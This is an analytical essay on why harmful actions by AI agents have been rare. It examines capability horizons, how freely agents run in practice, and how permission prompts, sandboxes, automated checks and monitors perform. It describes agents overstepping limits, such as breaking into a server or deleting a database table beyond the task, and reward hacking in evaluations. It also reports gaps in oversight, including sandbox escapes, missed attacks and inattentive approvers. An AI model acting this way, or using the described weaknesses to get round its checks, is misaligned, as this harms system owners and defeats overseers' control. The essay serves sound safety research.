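A company would rarely leave an agent alone with work that it finishes half the time. A simple calculation gives a rough idea of what a 50% horizon implies at higher rates. Suppose an agent has the same small chance of a fatal mistake in every stretch of a task, however long it has been going. Its chance of completing a task of length t is then 2^(−t/h), and the length it completes with probability p is

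t = h × ln(1/p) / ln 2

This multiplies the horizon by 0.322 for 80% success and by 0.0145 for 99% success. A 27-hour horizon becomes about 8.7 hours at 80% and about 23 minutes at 99%.

Assuming a constant failure rate simplifies METR's curve, and the measurements suggest that it overestimates the 80% horizon. For GPT-5 it predicts 44 minutes, but METR found 25. The gap was wider in early 2026, when the best 50% horizon was about 12 hours and the best 80% horizon was about an hour and ten minutes. The same tenfold ratio would reduce 27 hours to less than three.

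The simplification errs in the opposite direction on very long tasks. The next table compares it with METR's formula, using GPT-5's value of β because that value is easy to calculate. Both columns assume a 27-hour horizon, and the last row extends both curves well beyond it.

| | Constant failure rate | METR's formula with GPT-5's slope |
|---|---|---|
| Length completed 80% of the time | 8.7 hours | 4.9 hours |
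| Length completed 99% of the time | 23 minutes | 6 minutes |
| Chance of completing a 160-hour task | 1.6% | 19% |

METR does not publish a 99% horizon. Estimating one would require many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few broken tasks could distort the result. The 99% row is therefore only a reason to doubt that an agent with a day-long 50% horizon can be relied on to complete day-long tasks.

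A 50% horizon describes an agent's average success across tasks of a given length, and its chance of success on any one of them can be much higher or lower. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Much of its failure therefore depended on the kind of task rather than on chance. An agent with a two-hour horizon may succeed reliably at some two-hour tasks and fail at others however many times it tries.

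### How reliable a harmful agent has to be

Some harms require only one success. In the sales report example, the agent needs a single way into the server and can try again if its first idea fails. With ten independent tries, each with a 50% chance of success, it would get in 99.9% of the time. If its results followed GPT-5's pattern of thirds, with a 50% chance on the mixed third, ten tries would raise its chance from 50% to only about 67%. A thousand agents facing a thousand different servers would still get into many of them. For this kind of harm, the 50% horizon understates the danger, and even a 5% success rate could matter.

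Other harms require a long run without a serious mistake. An agent trying to stay hidden in a company's network for a month, or to keep a copy of itself running while people tried to shut it down, could not start again after being noticed. For these harms, the high-reliability horizon matters more. The difference between 1.6% and 19% in the table also matters, because a month of working time is about 160 hours and nobody has enough data on tasks that long to say which curve is more accurate.

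An agent can do harm even when it fails its task. Suppose the sales agent breaks into the server, copies the wrong figures and delivers a useless report. A benchmark would record a failure, but the break-in would still have harmed the server's owner. Because tests are scored on the finished product, they can understate c for harms that occur partway through a task.

These distinctions weaken the inference from "agents fail at long tasks" to "agents cannot do much damage". The inference is reasonable for sustained campaigns, but much less so for a break-in that would take a skilled person three hours, a task length within the 50% horizon of the best models by December 2025.

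### Clean tasks and cheating

METR designs its tasks to be self-contained, with clear instructions and a result that a program can check. Most ordinary work depends on earlier conversations, unwritten habits and other people, and somebody has to judge whether the result is good. Agents did worse on the messier tasks in METR's original study. Their performance also dropped substantially when METR graded their work as a whole instead of by automatic tests, which code can pass even if no colleague would accept it.

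Training methods probably widen this gap. In reinforcement learning, a model tries many solutions, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. This is easiest to set up when a program can do the scoring. Epoch AI, a research group, found that progress had sped up on three measures, all concentrated in programming and mathematics, but cautioned that it might not have sped up in the same way on tasks whose answers are harder to check.

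In one exercise in METR's November revision, models designed new tests of AI systems for METR's staff, who judged none of them useful. In another, models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Sayash Kapoor, who co-wrote *AI as Normal Technology*, welcomed the new exercises and was unsurprised by the results. On METR's coding and optimisation tasks, by contrast, models usually matched or beat the skilled people who had tried them.

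Cheating, or reward hacking, also complicates the scores. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) says that an automated review of GPT-5's reasoning found many cases. METR uses language models and keyword searches to look for reward hacking in its runs, and human reviewers then decide whether to change the score. Any cheating they miss makes the measured time horizon too long. When they correct for cheating, the score leaves out the ability the agent showed by finding an unintended route to a result, so a short horizon is less reassuring than it may seem.

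The published time horizons also cover only public models, and METR warns against treating them as a complete record of the most capable ones. AI companies test stronger systems before release, so agents inside a company may become capable enough to cause goal-driven harm some months before the published horizons reflect that ability.

### Results on real work

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) reports how well the company's agents complete research tasks that its own staff give them. An AI classifier read the records of each session, estimated how long the task would have taken a person, and judged whether the agent succeeded. The analysis excluded sessions whose outcome was uncertain. Success rates generally rose between January and July, but over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks in the previous six months had needed at least one human intervention. OpenAI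 also announced that it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern". This is consistent with the need for intervention, because OpenAI defined the intern as a system that works under human direction on well-defined tasks, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

The November sequel, OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), reports how often agents completed tasks without human help. In October they completed 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. On tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13% to 35%, as EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reported. Success depended more on the kind of work than on its length. Agents succeeded at 79% of jobs monitoring training runs but only 25% of jobs writing the code that serves models to users.

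Drawing a curve of the type METR uses through the middle of OpenAI's two time bands gives a 50% horizon of about 50 minutes in March 2026 and about two and a quarter hours in October. METR had measured almost the same values on its own tasks in March and August 2025. By this rough estimate, unaided performance on real research ran a little over a year behind the benchmark. Two points are too few to check the curve, and the mix of tasks changed during the year as researchers handed over more ambitious work.

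The same curves suggest that the length of task agents could complete 80% of the time hardly increased, from about 13 minutes in March to about 16 in October. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) calculates a similar figure, about 12 minutes, from OpenAI's internal data. At the same success rate, estimates extrapolated from METR's measurements are 33 times as long as that figure and 41 times as long as the one for Google. Naam concludes that the famous charts badly mislead people about both agents' current ability and how fast it is improving.

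Comparing the horizons at 80% success exaggerates the gap, because some of the tasks that researchers hand over may be impossible, an objection Naam discusses in an addendum. If nobody could complete 15% of the requests, an agent would need to succeed at 94% of the others to reach 80% overall, and its 80% horizon would shrink to minutes however skilled it was. METR removes broken tasks from its tests, but offices don't screen out impossible requests. Human researchers also ask colleagues for help, so needing an intervention doesn't always show inability. The gap is still large at 50% success, where 27 hours is about twelve times two and a quarter.

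For a more direct comparison, Epoch AI's staff gave six models real tasks from their own work. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none of them, including the two models with the highest scores on the group's index of AI capabilities, met the standard that Epoch AI sets for its employees. Meeting an employer's standard takes more than completing a task, and much more than a harmful action requires, since a break-in can succeed without good style.

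People have kept using agents even though they often fail. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that some AI researchers were spending up to $23,000 a day on coding agents. An agent that fails half its tasks can still be worth running all day if its failures are easy to spot and discard, and each run is another opportunity for an out-of-scope action.

### How far the claim held

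The claim that agents fail at long tasks was mostly right in 2025. In December, the best public model's time horizon on tidy software tasks was still under five hours, and it was reliable only on much shorter tasks. An agent attempting a harmful project that needed several days of skilled work would very probably have failed. Inability is therefore a good explanation for why there were no sustained campaigns that year, but a weaker one for why there were no short break-ins.

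By early 2026, the length of task that agents could complete depended on the kind of work. In March, OpenAI's agents were completing only 13% of four-to-eight-hour research tasks without help, so office workers who called agents unreliable were right. On well-specified programming tasks, the best model probably had an even chance of completing work that takes a person most of a working day, but the tests were no longer hard enough to give a much more precise estimate.

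At the end of 2026, the claim is still true of messy work that needs judgement or near-perfect reliability, but false of many day-long tasks with a checkable result. Hacking falls largely in the second group. An intruder knows at once whether a password works or a file has opened, so an agent can correct its mistakes without anyone judging its progress. Cybersecurity is also one of the three fields from which METR draws most of its tasks. Low ability therefore stopped being a good explanation for the rarity of break-ins sooner than it did for the rarity of harms that depend on months of planning or on managing people.

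## How long and how freely agents run in practice

Goal-driven harms could have stayed rare even after agents became able to carry out short break-ins, if people seldom left agents alone long enough to attempt one. This half of the limited-autonomy explanation concerns how people use agents, and AI companies hold most of the records that could test it.

### Anthropic's study of early 2026

The most detailed public evidence comes from Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026), which drew on millions of interactions from two sources. In Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, the researchers could follow each session from start to finish. On Anthropic's API, which thousands of customers use to connect their own software to Claude, they could see only individual tool calls, such as running one command or sending one email, and could not link them into sessions.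 Privacy rules kept the researchers from reading the records themselves, so Claude classified them, and the researchers checked its classifications against internal data where they could.

The researchers measured the length of turns in Claude Code. A turn begins when the agent starts work and ends when it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted by the user. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds and had hardly changed in months. But the 99.9th percentile, the length that only one turn in a thousand exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes in late September 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026.

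An agent can take many actions in a short turn. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from October to April. A typical session had about four turns, and each user prompt led to around ten actions on average, sometimes over 100. People made about 70% of the planning decisions (what to do) but only 20% of the execution decisions (how to do it). Goal-driven harm usually arises from execution decisions. In the sales report example, the manager asks for the report, and the agent decides how to get the figures.

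At four turns a session, those 400,000 sessions contained roughly 1.6 million turns. Very long turns were a tiny share of use, but even the longest 0.1% would number 1,600.

### Whether models could have handled more freedom

Anthropic concluded that there was a "deployment overhang", meaning that models could handle more autonomy than people gave them. Its main argument is that the longest turns grew steadily longer through several model releases. If ability had been the limit, their length should have jumped whenever a better model came out. Steady growth better fits gradual causes, such as users coming to trust the agent, giving it more ambitious work, or benefiting from product improvements.

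The argument is reasonable but not conclusive. Users don't all switch models on release day, and Anthropic plotted a seven-day average, so a sudden change would look gradual. A better model may also finish the same work faster, which shortens turns and could hide a jump. The longest turns became somewhat shorter after mid-January although the models had not become worse, which is stronger evidence that turn length changes for reasons other than ability. Anthropic guesses that a doubling of the user base changed the mix of sessions, and that people returning from the holidays swapped hobby projects for more tightly defined work.

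Anthropic also found that, among its own staff, Claude Code's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled from August to December 2025, while the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. Giving the agent more freedom evidently did not make the results worse. But the models improved over the same months, so this does not show that the August models could have managed with less help.

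A third comparison, between Claude Opus 4.5's time horizon of nearly five hours and the 99.9th percentile turn of about 42 minutes, is weaker than it looks. As Anthropic points out, a time horizon measures how long a task would take a person, not how long the model runs. At five times a person's speed, the model would need only an hour for a five-hour task, so the longest turns were already fairly close to what it could do. Most of the unused capacity was in ordinary sessions, where people mainly asked for small tasks.

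If trust limits agents' freedom more than ability does, opportunities for harm can grow without any new model when users change their habits or a developer changes a default setting.

### Fewer approvals and more interruptions

At the time, Claude Code asked the user to approve each action by default. Users with fewer than 50 sessions turned on full auto-approval in roughly 20% of sessions, and by 750 sessions the rate was over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for users with around ten sessions. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from checking each step in advance to letting the agent work and stepping in when something goes wrong. Experienced users may also interrupt more because they attempt harder tasks.

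The most common reason for interrupting an agent was to supply missing context or a correction (32%), followed by the agent being slow or doing too much (17%). Stopping a dangerous action was not among the common reasons. A high interruption rate is therefore good evidence that someone was at the keyboard, but not that they were preventing harm.

Claude also stopped on its own. On the most complex tasks, it asked for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest ones, and more often than people interrupted it. In 12% of its stops, it asked for missing credentials or access, as the agent in the sales report example could have done when it was denied access to the server. These stops give some support to the no-tendency explanation, but Anthropic did not count how often an agent without access found a way around the obstacle. Asking also works only if someone is available to answer.

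In a sample of 998,481 tool calls on Anthropic's API, 80% appeared to come from agents with at least one safeguard, 73% appeared to have a person involved in some way, and only 0.8% appeared irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. That means about 270,000 calls had no apparent human involvement and about 8,000 appeared irreversible. Anthropic did not say how many calls were in both groups.

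When Claude found no human involvement, it was nearly always right, but it sometimes reported involvement where there was none, so 73% is an upper bound on the involvement visible in the records. The true level could be higher, because customers may review an agent's work later in systems that Anthropic cannot see. Many of the riskiest calls were probably security tests rather than real work.

People were also less involved in harder tasks. They were involved in 87% of calls on the simplest tasks, such as editing a line of code, but in 67% on highly complex ones, such as writing a compiler or finding unknown security flaws. Approving every step becomes impractical as the number of steps grows.

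### The settings people chose

By the middle of 2026 many users had switched off at least some of the prompts. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), published in August, gives figures for June:

| Setting or habit | How common |
|---|---|
| Started in bypass mode | 25% of interactive sessions |
| Had ever used bypass mode or chosen "don't ask again" for shell commands | 62% of users |
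| Had written a rule by hand that allowed shell commands without asking | 49.5% of active command-line users |

A shell command is a typed instruction to the computer's operating system, and it can do almost anything the user's account can do. Only 5% of command-line users had a rule allowing every such command. Another 43% had a rule allowing any program in a language such as Python, which is nearly as permissive because a Python program can run other commands. The share of users with rules they had written themselves was growing by about one percentage point a week.

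The 62% includes anyone who clicked "don't ask again" even once, so it overstates how many people routinely worked without prompts. The 25% comes closer to measuring unsupervised use, though a person may watch a whole session in bypass mode. The 25% is not evidence of a decline from the auto-approval rates of 20% to 40% in the February study, because Anthropic counted different things in the two cases. Anthropic had a reason to emphasise lax habits, since it was announcing a replacement for the prompts, but it took the rule counts from users' settings files, which leave little room for interpretation.

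Programmers describe themselves as more careful than these settings suggest. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), an October study of software practitioners, found that 70.1% of survey participants reported paying close attention to permissions. But one interviewee often approved requests without much thought when "in a rush to deliver something", and another stopped worrying once the requests began to look alike. The study's figures do not contradict Anthropic's, because the two cover different people and because someone can read the first twenty requests closely and then choose "don't ask again".

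### From a person to an automated check

On August 14, 2026, Anthropic made "auto mode" the default for new Claude Code sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans. In this mode, an automated check replaces the permission prompts. If the check blocks three actions in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user for permission. Users who had already set their own default kept it unless they accepted an invitation to switch. Enterprise and API customers still had to opt in, but Anthropic planned to make auto mode their default within about a month.

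On October 22 Anthropic announced that auto mode would become the default the following week for new sessions in most Claude apps on the Pro, Max and Team plans. This extended the arrangement beyond the programming tool. Anthropic was to email Enterprise administrators before the change reached their organisations.

After the switch, users who had kept the original default no longer routinely approved each action, while users who moved from bypass mode gained an automated check. In Anthropic's own tests, this check caught far more dangerous commands than people did. From August, agents on these plans could therefore routinely act without a person's approval, though not necessarily without any control. The change weakened the limited-autonomy explanation, which depends on people being present. Any remaining safety depended more on the automated check, which falls under the prevention explanation.

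### Many agents at once, and agents left overnight

People inside AI companies used agents more heavily than most customers did. OpenAI reported in September that by mid-August its research organisation was running 3.1 eight-hour workdays of agent time for every workday of human labour. Before June, agents had run for less total time than people worked. At the August level, researchers who did nothing but watch their agents could have spent about 19 minutes on each hour of agent work. The number of researchers running four or more agents at once was also rising.

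The heaviest users had far less time to watch each hour of their agents' work. OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work* (2026) reports that by June, people at the 99th percentile of daily use inside the company regularly generated more than 60 hours of agent turns a day, equivalent to more than two and a half agents running around the clock. Someone working an eight-hour day could spend at most eight minutes watching each hour of that work.

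OpenAI's customers were also giving agents bigger tasks. By May, 25.6% of a random sample of individual users of Codex, the company's coding agent, had made at least one request that would take a person more than eight hours, by a model's estimate. This does not show that the agents finished those tasks or that users left them to run unattended.

Public evidence on overnight runs consists mostly of examples. Anthropic describes how Nuro, a self-driving technology company, has research agents work through the night and return finished code for engineers to review in the morning. *GenericAgent* (2026) describes a session in which an agent began work once its user had been away for 30 minutes and chose its own tasks. Its policy barred it from making payments, publishing externally or making destructive changes to the system. Osmani, in *Agentic Autonomy Levels*, lists features in Claude Code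 and Codex for scheduled, repeating and background work, and describes "management by exception", in which people step in only when something fails. Developers clearly expected customers to leave agents running unattended, but none of these sources gives the share of runs that nobody watched.

Outside programming, some products gave users little opportunity to supervise them. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026) examined 30 deployed agents. Browser agents, which operate websites for a user, gave people few chances to intervene during a task. Six of the 30 products could start work on a trigger, such as a new email or a database change, and run with no person involved. Twelve either offered no usage monitoring or alerted users only when they reached a usage limit. These findings describe how the products were designed, and a company may still use such an agent only for a simple task such as sorting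 email.

### What human steering means at Google

Google's figures seem to show people much more firmly in control. Huxiu (2026), a Chinese technology site, reported that by September 2026 AI carried out 91.3% of code changes inside Google DeepMind. But only 11.9% of requests to merge code counted as fully autonomous, meaning they took fewer than three rounds of human instruction. For the other 88%, people set the direction, corrected the agent or rewrote parts of the code. *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), a Google safety report from October, likewise found that the company had automated some parts of AI research but that humans remained involved.

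In late November, DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the lab's progress (The News International, *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases*, 2026). In this process, AI systems help scientists build the next generation of systems. Agents can contribute a great deal to research in this way while people keep steering them.

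However, people can steer an agent without watching it closely. A researcher might give an agent four instructions in an afternoon and leave it alone for an hour after each. DeepMind would count that work among the 88%, although nobody watched most of it.

The Decoder's *Google says 75 percent of its new code is now written by AI* describes AI generating most new code and human developers then reviewing it. Reviewers can catch faulty code but may not notice what the agent did while writing it. If the sales agent had broken into a server, its report would have looked normal. Looking for such behaviour requires reading the record of the agent's actions. In June, Google DeepMind (2026) described a prototype monitor that had analysed a million coding-agent tasks and referred suspicious events to people. It reviewed the records separately from the agents' work, so it could find an out-of-scope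 action but not necessarily stop it.

### Who was supervising, and until when

All these records probably understate unsupervised use. Both of Anthropic's Claude Code studies cover only interactive sessions, in which a person exchanges messages with the agent. The 45-second median therefore excludes runs started by a script or schedule, even though non-interactive use is a substantial share of activity, according to the June study. None of the company records covers agents that people run on their own computers with downloadable models.

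The detailed evidence is mostly about programming, which made up nearly half of the tool calls on Anthropic's API and almost all use of Claude Code. Programmers can test an agent's work quickly, which makes the agent easier to trust. Lawyers and doctors may have to redo much of the work to check it, so they may have allowed agents less freedom. Other developers' customers may also behave differently from Anthropic's.

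With those limits, the claim that agents seldom ran unsupervised fits new and occasional users of Claude Code until about the middle of 2026. Most of them kept the approval prompts, and their agents usually stopped within a minute. The claim was already doubtful for experienced users at the start of the year, when over 40% of their sessions ran on full auto-approval. By August it was untenable inside OpenAI's research organisation, because agents were doing too much for people to watch. On August 14, routine human approval stopped being the default for new Claude Code sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans.

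About a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions in June started in bypass mode, so a lack of freedom alone cannot explain why there were so few harms. A lack of valuable targets might explain more. Most agent actions on the API in early 2026 were low-risk, and many unsupervised programming sessions probably gave the agent little reason to enter anyone else's system. That protection weakens as people give agents more consequential work. The share of Claude Code sessions spent operating software, including deploying programs and running live systems, rose from 14% in October 2025 to 21% in April 2026.

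## How permission prompts, sandboxes and automated checks work, and how much they stop

By the middle of 2026 many agents were acting without a person's approval. Whether oversight explains the small number of harms therefore depends on what the other controls could stop, and on how much the approvals had been stopping before. To see how the controls fit together, suppose a developer asks a programming agent to get a failed database update to run. An old table of customer notes is blocking the update, so the agent proposes a command that deletes the table. The developer did not ask for that, and the company still uses the notes. If the command runs, the loss is goal-driven harm, because the agent chose to delete the table to complete the update.

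### Standing rules

The first control is a set of rules that the developer or the employer wrote in advance. In Claude Code, a rule can allow an action, forbid it or require a prompt. OpenAI says Codex has similar rules for commands that begin in a particular way. The software applies the rules mechanically, so a rule that forbids the database program always stops the deletion, but it also stops the update that the developer wanted.

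These rules match patterns, such as the name of a command or the location of a file, so they cannot express "delete no table that anybody still uses". *When "Do Not" Is Not Deny* (2026) compared the plain-language security instructions that programmers write for Claude Code with the built-in controls that might enforce them. A classifier estimated that the controls covered 16.6% of the instructions, but a check against human labels showed that this figure was too high. For instance, no permission pattern can enforce "Never commit secrets", because the patterns do not inspect what a file contains. An instruction without a matching rule works only if the agent follows it.

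Rules that allow actions have the opposite weakness, since a broad one lets the deletion through before anyone reads it. Claude Code therefore suspends the broadest of these rules while auto mode is on.

### The prompt or the automated check

If no rule decides whether a command can run, Claude Code in manual mode shows it to the developer and waits for approval. Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* says that most file edits, shell commands and network requests trigger such a prompt. The developer can refuse any action, including one that no rule covers. They may also know something that isn't in any log, such as that the sales team reads the notes every Monday. But the prompt protects the table only if the developer reads the command and recognises what it would do.

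In auto mode, a second model decides whether to allow an action. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, it doesn't review actions that only read or search. It also doesn't review edits to files inside the project folder, because programmers can inspect and undo those edits with version control. It does review shell commands, including the one that deletes the table. The first stage of the review gives a quick yes or no and leans towards blocking. If it flags an action, the model reasons about that action in a second stage before deciding. On 10,000 real actions by agents working for Anthropic's staff, the first stage alone would have blocked 8.5% of the harmless ones, and the two stages together blocked 0.4%.

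The check receives the user's messages and the agent's actions, but not the agent's explanations or the results of its earlier commands. Anthropic leaves out the explanations so that they cannot lead the check to approve an action it would otherwise block, and the results mainly because they may contain an attacker's instructions. The check can therefore miss relevant context. In the example, it would receive the delete command but not the earlier query result showing that somebody added a note yesterday.

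Its instructions partly make up for this by treating anything the agent chose itself as unauthorised until the user approves it. The developer asked for a working update and never mentioned a deletion, so the check should block the command. The agent then receives the refusal with an instruction to find a safer way, such as renaming the table. If the check keeps blocking actions in a run with no user to ask, Claude Code ends the run.

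Sometimes the text of a command reveals too little to judge whether it is safe. *Shall We Approve?* (2026) describes a case in which a user told an agent to run a database migration. Auto mode allowed the command, which also deleted three tables. The paper's approval system first tries each command in a sandbox and gives the approving model a short report of the effects. Here the report showed the database shrinking from 32 to 20 kilobytes, so the system blocked the command. The agent then backed up the database and ran only the migration. The original deletion would have been a mistake, since the agent did exactly what the user asked, but the same trial run would also expose a deletion that an agent had chosen for itself.

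### Sandboxes, credentials and monitors

A sandbox blocks actions without assessing whether they are harmful. OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* explains that, by default, Codex runs without network access and the operating system enforces limits that typically confine it to the current project. If the customer database is on another machine, the delete command cannot reach it, whatever the agent or the developer believes about the table. If the database is a file in the project folder, the sandbox permits the deletion, because the agent needs to change files there.

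An agent that needs to go beyond its sandbox can ask for permission. A person reviews the request or, in OpenAI's equivalent of auto mode, a reviewing agent does. OpenAI's *Auto-review* says the limits on files and network access stay the same whoever reviews the request. OpenAI reports that sessions with the automated reviewer stop for a person roughly 200 times less often than sessions with manual approval, and that the reviewer approves around 99% of the requests it receives. OpenAI's *Running Codex safely* says the reviewer can approve even a high-risk action if the user has authorised it clearly enough.

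Anthropic notes that sandboxes take work to maintain, since each new capability must be configured, and that tasks requiring the network or the host computer break the isolation. Models can also escape from sandboxes. In research by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) and others, cited by the security newsletter Resilient Cyber, leading models reliably escaped badly configured ones and managed some harder escapes about 40% of the time.

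The database is the last barrier, because it accepts or refuses a command according to the permissions of the account the agent is using. If that account can read tables but not delete them, a deletion fails even if the developer approved it without looking. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents, and 53% said they restricted what their agents could access. Restricting access doesn't help when the task requires the dangerous permission. For example, an account that can carry out database updates can often delete tables too.

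If the command gets past all of this, a monitor can still find it in the log and trigger automatic safeguards or human review (AISI, *Technical primer*, 2026). A monitor that reads the log an hour later cannot save the table, but it can alert somebody while a backup still exists and before the agent does the same to another table. Only 20% of the developers in Wu and colleagues' survey logged or audited their agents' actions. Monitoring may also be getting less dependable. In December, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reported for AISI that many of the properties that let people oversee frontier models were weakening, some faster than the institute had expected.

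### The experiment with 1,053 testers

Most of the measurements compare human review with automated checks. Anthropic published the largest comparison in August 2026 to support making auto mode the default in Claude Code.

Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor to work in an environment built for the study. The testers knew only that it was a coding study and that somebody was evaluating them. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt was changed so that it showed a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Approving it did no damage because only the text had changed.

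The testers refused 143 of the 1,053 dangerous commands (13.6%), while auto mode blocked 937 (89%). Anthropic also reported how often the two disagreed, which is enough to calculate how many commands were stopped by both, by only one, or by neither.

| | Auto mode blocked | Auto mode allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

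Requiring approval from both the testers and auto mode would have stopped 943 commands (89.6%), hardly more than auto mode stopped alone. The testers added little because they refused only 5% of the commands that auto mode allowed, compared with about 15% of those it blocked.

Testers also did worse as sessions went on. They blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while auto mode's rate did not change. Boredom probably explains most of the decline. But each tester faced only one dangerous command, so the figures compare different people at different points in a session. If testers who clicked quickly were more likely to reach a fiftieth prompt, some of the decline would come from differences between testers.

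In ordinary use, people approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts. Many may be approving by reflex, as Anthropic infers, but the rate would also be high if people read carefully and most prompts were safe. If one prompt in a thousand proposed something dangerous, a developer who read every word would approve 99.9% of them. OpenAI's automated reviewer, which does not get tired, approves around 99%. The experiment is much better evidence of inattention because the correct answer was known.

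People reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents before starting work, compared with 3% of permission prompts. They evidently read some of what an agent shows them. A plan is usually in plain language and comes when changing course is easy. Rejecting one often means only that the user would prefer another approach, so the 39% doesn't measure how many dangers people caught. Still, it suggests that a person would be more likely to save the customer notes if the plan mentioned deleting them. Often the plan wouldn't mention this, because the agent might discover the obstacle only after starting work.

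### Whether people do better with their own work

The testers had no stake in what they were protecting, and a developer whose own customers' notes were at risk might look more closely. But the testers knew someone was assessing them, which should have made them more careful than usual.

In *Let the Agent Do It?*, 47.7% of the practitioners who answered questions about permissions said they read requests carefully, while 33.6% said they skimmed them and 20.6% said they approved by default (they could choose more than one answer). About a third said they had become less careful over time. But 76.6% said they looked more closely at requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges, so a request to delete a table should get more attention than a routine command.

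Wu and colleagues' survey gives less reason to expect people to be careful when the stakes are high. In it, 64% of developers often approved at least one type of agent action without close review. The share was still 61% among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote. Developers on safety-critical systems, where a failure could injure somebody, reported approving actions without close review more often than others did for six of the seven types of action in the survey. So did developers who had heard of security incidents involving agents. Both groups may just use agents more. The answers are also self-reports from volunteers, but any errors probably overstate how careful the developers were.

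People catch far more threats when they expect them. The software consultant Alex Wauters made a browser game in which players approve or deny an agent's commands against the clock. Wauters (2026) analysed 409,000 decisions from the game in *Humans missed 1 in 3 threats approving AI agent commands*. Players stopped about two thirds of the threats on average, and almost nine in ten of the obviously destructive ones. But they knew that threats were coming, and about 34% of the commands were threats. Some players did well by refusing nearly everything. Only 20.8% of players caught every threat while blocking no more than a fifth of the safe commands.

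*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) reports a preregistered experiment with 113 people from outside the software industry. Each supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond the assigned tasks. Participants who had to approve every action blocked 59.6% of these overreaching actions. The prompts were few and in plain language, which probably explains much of the difference from Anthropic's 13.6%. Some of the approvals may not have been errors, since one of the seven actions was calling the airport to confirm a flight. Approving the permanent deletion of an old work timesheet was more clearly an error, and about 35% of these participants did so.

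A second group in Yan's experiment had a model review each action and refer the doubtful ones to them. The model flagged all seven unrequested actions, but participants approved them 46% of the time. A third group wrote standing rules in advance. They blocked only about 40% of the unrequested actions, largely because they chose "ask me" for 81% of their rules and then said yes when asked. When a control detects a problem but leaves the decision to a person, that person can therefore still approve much of what it caught. Auto mode blocks the action first and asks the user only after repeated refusals.

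The figures, which range from about 14% to about 67%, describe different situations. Everyday programming most resembles the one with the lowest figure, because dangerous commands are rare and the prompts are technical and repetitive. Nobody has shown that 13.6% is the exact rate for developers guarding their own systems, but the true rate would have to be several times higher for manual approval to be a strong barrier.

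### Flagged sessions and outside attackers

Anthropic also compared manual approval with auto mode in real use. It took Claude Code sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review, using only accounts that had agreed to share data. A model rated each session on how severe any harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Harm counted as serious if it scored at least 7 out of 10, a level that included deleting rows from a company's live database.

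Among flagged sessions, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a serious harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. The gap appeared at every severity level Anthropic tested.

These are shares of flagged sessions, so they do not give the rate of harm in all sessions. Suppose the safety systems flagged 1% of manual sessions and 3% of auto-mode sessions, perhaps because people gave auto mode longer tasks. In 100,000 sessions of each kind, serious unrequested harm would occur in 63 manual sessions and 72 auto-mode sessions, even though auto mode had the lower share among flagged sessions. If the systems flagged both kinds equally often, serious unrequested harm would be more than twice as common in manual sessions. Anthropic did not report the flagging rates.

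Auto mode was also still optional in those months, so users chose whether to use it. Those who opted in may have been more skilled, or may have avoided using it near live systems. Session length could bias the result the other way, because longer sessions contain more actions that might go wrong. The comparison supports the experiment but is not strong evidence by itself.

Apollo Research, the safety organisation, spent two weeks testing the check by inserting synthetic attacks into records of real programming work. It gave Anthropic some of the attacks that had succeeded. After Anthropic had strengthened the check, Apollo tried a separate set that the company never saw. On that set, the check caught about half of the attacks it had previously missed, but missed about 2% of those it had previously caught. Over both sets, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. The improvement on unseen attacks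 is more convincing, since the overall figure includes attacks that Anthropic had used to fix the check. Anthropic warns against reading 7% as the miss rate in ordinary use, because the attacks were more malicious than anything Claude would do unprompted.

### How the automated checks do in other tests

Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about AI security, accepted in August that auto mode is better than constantly asking people to approve actions. But he objected that 11% of dangerous commands would still have gone through, and he wanted more independent confirmation of Anthropic's claims. He prefers to run agents without access to data or tools that could cause harm.

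A check that stops 89% of dangerous commands is less effective against an agent that keeps trying. If an agent made ten dangerous attempts, each with an independent 11% chance of getting past the check, at least one would succeed about 69% of the time. Raising the share stopped from 13.6% to 89% cuts the commands that get through by a factor of nearly eight, so about eight times as many attempts would cancel the gain. Attempts could increase, because Anthropic promotes auto mode partly as a way to let agents run for longer.

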